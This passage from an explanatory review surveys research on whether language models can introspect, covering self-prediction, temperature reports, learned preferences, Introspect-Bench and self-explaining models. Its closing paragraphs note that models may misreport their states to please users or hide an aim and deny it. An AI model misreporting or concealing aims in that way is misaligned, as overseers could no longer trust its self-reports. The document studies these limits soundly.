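The trained models could also partly predict how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent probability that the second letter is "a". In one test of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, although the training examples contained only its most likely answers. A different model trained on the same behaviour had an average error of 21.3 points.

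The advantage disappeared on longer tasks. When models predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response, they did no better than guessing the most common result. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

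Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model works out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then picks out the "u". This would explain the failures on longer tasks, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. This kind of simulation also avoids the endless regress of a program that predicts itself by running its own text, because the model simulates its response to the words about the mountain, which don't ask for a prediction.

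Self-simulation gives a model privileged access to its own answers, since an outsider that tried the same thing would get its own answer instead. But Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation doesn't require a second-order representation. A person can find out what she would say to a question by silently answering it, without learning why she would say it. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone who can run the model can learn its answer with certainty by asking it the original question.

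### The dispute over temperature

Binder and colleagues count a model's knowledge as introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data would lack it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a much weaker definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. In one of their two examples, both from Google's Gemini models, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating human writers.

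Their other example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. The software divides the model's score for each possible next word by the temperature, then converts the results into probabilities. If the only two candidates are "large" and "whimsical", and "large" scores 2 points more, the software will pick "large" 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88 per cent at 1 and 73 per cent at 2. Because this happens after the model has calculated its scores, the resulting words are the model's only evidence of the temperature.

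Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer, so the reports meet the definition of introspection. They call this a minimal example.

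In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The man can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever helped cause his report, but he hasn't introspected.

Song and colleagues also repeated the test with four newer models, asking for factual, ordinary or crazy sentences at many temperatures. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers then gave the sentences and prompts to all four models. A model judged its own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than chance. This counts against any special access, though a single sentence may be too little text for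 anyone to judge from.

Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of compute or less. The limit on compute matters because an outsider with full access to a model could eventually measure almost anything in it. Oddly, this means a model could stop introspecting without changing at all, if an engineer invented an equally reliable method that used no more compute. The definition works better as a guide to when it is worth asking a model about itself than as an account of what introspection is.

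### Whether there is a subject to introspect

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that current models can't introspect because introspection takes time and needs a subject that lasts through it. Each step in a conversation with a model is a separate event, which may happen in a different data centre from the last, and only the text of the conversation links the steps. Zakharova compares a model's reports to a fictional character's diary. The diary may read like introspection, but the character doesn't exist, and the author need not have introspected to write it.

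Comșa and Shanahan had anticipated part of this objection. Any model can continue another model's conversation as if it were its own, so they asked for the sentence and the report in a single response. Zakharova allows that something that exists only for a moment might still introspect, but argues that the model judges the temperature from text that another model could have written. It can therefore be right that the temperature is high but wrong about whose temperature it is, whereas someone who feels a toothache can't be wrong about whose toothache it is.

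Asking a model about "you" does not ensure that it answers about itself. In an experiment, Binder and colleagues addressed their questions to "you" even when training one model on another's behaviour, so GPT-4o learned to answer questions about what "you" would do by describing what Llama would do.

Zakharova's objection about misidentification is a good reason not to call the temperature reports introspection. The objection about a lasting subject matters less to the question of privileged access, because a report can be accurate and provide information people couldn't otherwise get, whether or not there is a subject behind it. Models also have some features that outlast any conversation, such as preferences that training built into their weights.

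### Reporting learned preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models new preferences of this kind and then asked about them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each of five features. Suppose Macbeth gives a weight of 60 to high ceilings and −30 to size, and two flats match on the other three features. Flat A scores 0.9 for ceilings and 0.8 for size, so it gets 54 − 24 = 30 from these two features. Flat B scores 0.5 and 0.1 and gets 30 − 3 = 27, so he chooses A.

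Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of a set of characters with random preferences, without showing the models how heavily each character weighed each feature. They used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the preferences were random, and without the fine-tuning the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

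The reports improved when the researchers trained the models to report accurately. After the models trained on half of the characters, the correlations for the other half were 0.74 and 0.75, close to those that people achieved in the study of choices between homes. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning may have taught a model both to choose like Macbeth and to describe Macbeth's tastes, in which case it could repeat the description without consulting whatever produces its choices. Their study also doesn't show that models know their preferences better than outsiders could. The researchers calculated the true weights from the models' choices, so an outsider who sees enough choices will estimate those weights more accurately than the model does.

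In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for signs that a model's reports and choices have a common source. They call a report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, on the same kind of choices and tested it at two stages. At the earlier stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At the later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report.

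The difference seems to depend on where the model stores its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another, and the results suggest the model came to store its preferences five or six layers earlier. The layers that put a preference into words may be unable to use one that appears only after them. The researchers tested this idea on a smaller, 40-layer model that had learned to choose well but not to report. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

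They then tried to identify faithful models without reading any reports. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one faithful and one unfaithful member, and estimated how much each part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting. The match between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 is an exact match. But they built every faithful model on the later version of Qwen and every unfaithful one on the earlier version, so the measure might reflect some other difference between the versions. It still needs testing on models with more varied histories.

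### Choosing a fair outsider

Introspect-Bench, a set of tests by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, again compares models with outsiders, but without training either of them for the task. It has four parts:

- The model predicts a particular word in its own response, up to the tenth.
- It predicts which side it would take in an ethical dilemma if it could first write out its reasoning.
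- It reads one of its own responses and picks out which of five similarly worded questions produced it.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did. If there were no advantage, a difference this large would arise about 2 per cent of the time. Nearly every model scored above 90 per cent on the clues, so that part of the test hardly separates them. Models that did well on one part often did poorly on another.

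The outside observers had a harder task than those in the earlier experiment because nobody had trained them on the other model's behaviour. They may have done worse because they knew less about that model. Naphade and colleagues see the lack of special training as a strength, since it shows what models can already do, but it makes the comparison less fair.

The results on ethical dilemmas can also be explained without looking inward. GPT-5.2's prediction of what it would decide after reasoning was closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answer was. In another model, the researchers found that when they asked for a prediction, the model drew on more of the text and relied less on a few words. They suggest that this leads it to consider the dilemma more carefully. If so, the model may predict its decision by thinking harder about the dilemma, much as Byrne says people learn what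 they believe by thinking about the world.

An outsider can also do well because it resembles the model it is judging. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain private information about whether it will answer a question correctly. The researchers recorded the activations of three models of similar size as they read questions, and trained simple classifiers to predict from them whether a particular model would answer correctly. Classifiers that used that model's own activations had no consistent advantage over those that used another model's.

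But the models mostly got the same questions right and the same questions wrong, matching on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. An outside model's activations could therefore predict whether another model would answer correctly just by reflecting whether the outside model would. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions for all three models, but still gave none on mathematical ones.

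Looking only at disagreements may exaggerate the advantage, because any sign that the outsider itself would succeed then leads to the wrong prediction about the other model. But the same method found no advantage in mathematics, so it doesn't produce one automatically. The subjects may differ because any model that reads a calculation can tell how hard it is, while whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training. These results concern what outside classifiers can find in a model's activations, which the model itself might be unable to report.

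### Models trained to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own internal workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with three kinds of question:

- What sort of text makes a given feature active? A feature that responds to "Tokyo" and "Paris" might stand for city names.
- How would the model's output change if someone replaced some of its activations with those from a different input?
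- How would its output change if someone removed certain words from the input, such as a hint?

The correct answers came from experiments on the model. To find out whether a hint mattered, for example, the researchers ran the model with and without it. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on tens of thousands of questions and answers and tested it on new questions. For questions about features, they inserted the feature's pattern of activations into the copy where it would normally receive a word.

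To test whether a model is better at explaining itself than other models are, the researchers trained other models to explain the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives scores out of 100 for how closely the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. It also shows how well descriptions of whole activation patterns, which the training had not covered, predicted the model's activity.

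| Model giving the explanation | Features | Whole patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Without training, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40.1 at describing features, so most of its skill came from the training. Once trained, it did much better on whole patterns than the unrelated model, and better than a related model nearly nine times its size. Li and colleagues also found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on the other two kinds of question.

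But its close relative did just as well, which suggests that the advantage comes from using nearly the same internal code rather than from being the same system. The larger model's results support this. Its activations have a different size, so the researchers had to convert the smaller model's activations into its format. When they didn't train this conversion beforehand, the larger model scored only 12.6 on whole patterns. A model can therefore have an advantage over most outsiders and share it with its relatives.

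The copy that gives the explanations is also not quite the same as the original model they describe, because fine-tuning has changed it. Li and colleagues accept this because they mainly want to understand the original.

*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) points out that training a model to explain its current self can change the behaviour it has to explain. For example, researchers might train a medical model to say, correctly, that it tends to agree with whatever diagnosis the user suggests. If the training also changes how the model makes diagnoses, the statement may no longer be true. The researchers can run new experiments and train the model on the new answers, which may change it again, or they can use the old answers and hope that its behaviour hasn't shifted much.

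The forecaster had the same problem with turnout, and the same solution could work here. A description of a model is a fixed point if it is true after the model is trained on it. Li hopes to use this to make a model ignore users' suggestions, by training it to say that it ignores them. Its statement would then be accurate and useful, but many philosophers would not count it as introspection, because the model would not have detected anything that was already there.

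*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that models' self-reports are fairly weak evidence and need independent checks. A model may invent a plausible explanation, express too much confidence in it or give a different one when the question is reworded. It may also misreport its states to please a user or to hide an aim. The review notes that models trained to reveal hidden aims can do so with high accuracy, so some of these failures may come from current training methods rather than from a basic limit on what models can report.

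Barez and colleagues recommend testing a self-report by intervening on the model. If a model says a certain feature led to its answer, researchers can remove the feature and see whether the answer changes. They can also rephrase the question or compare the report with results from other methods. The review recommends self-reports mainly as a quick source of ideas about where to look. It warns against relying on them to show that a model has no hidden aim, since a model hiding one could also deny having it.
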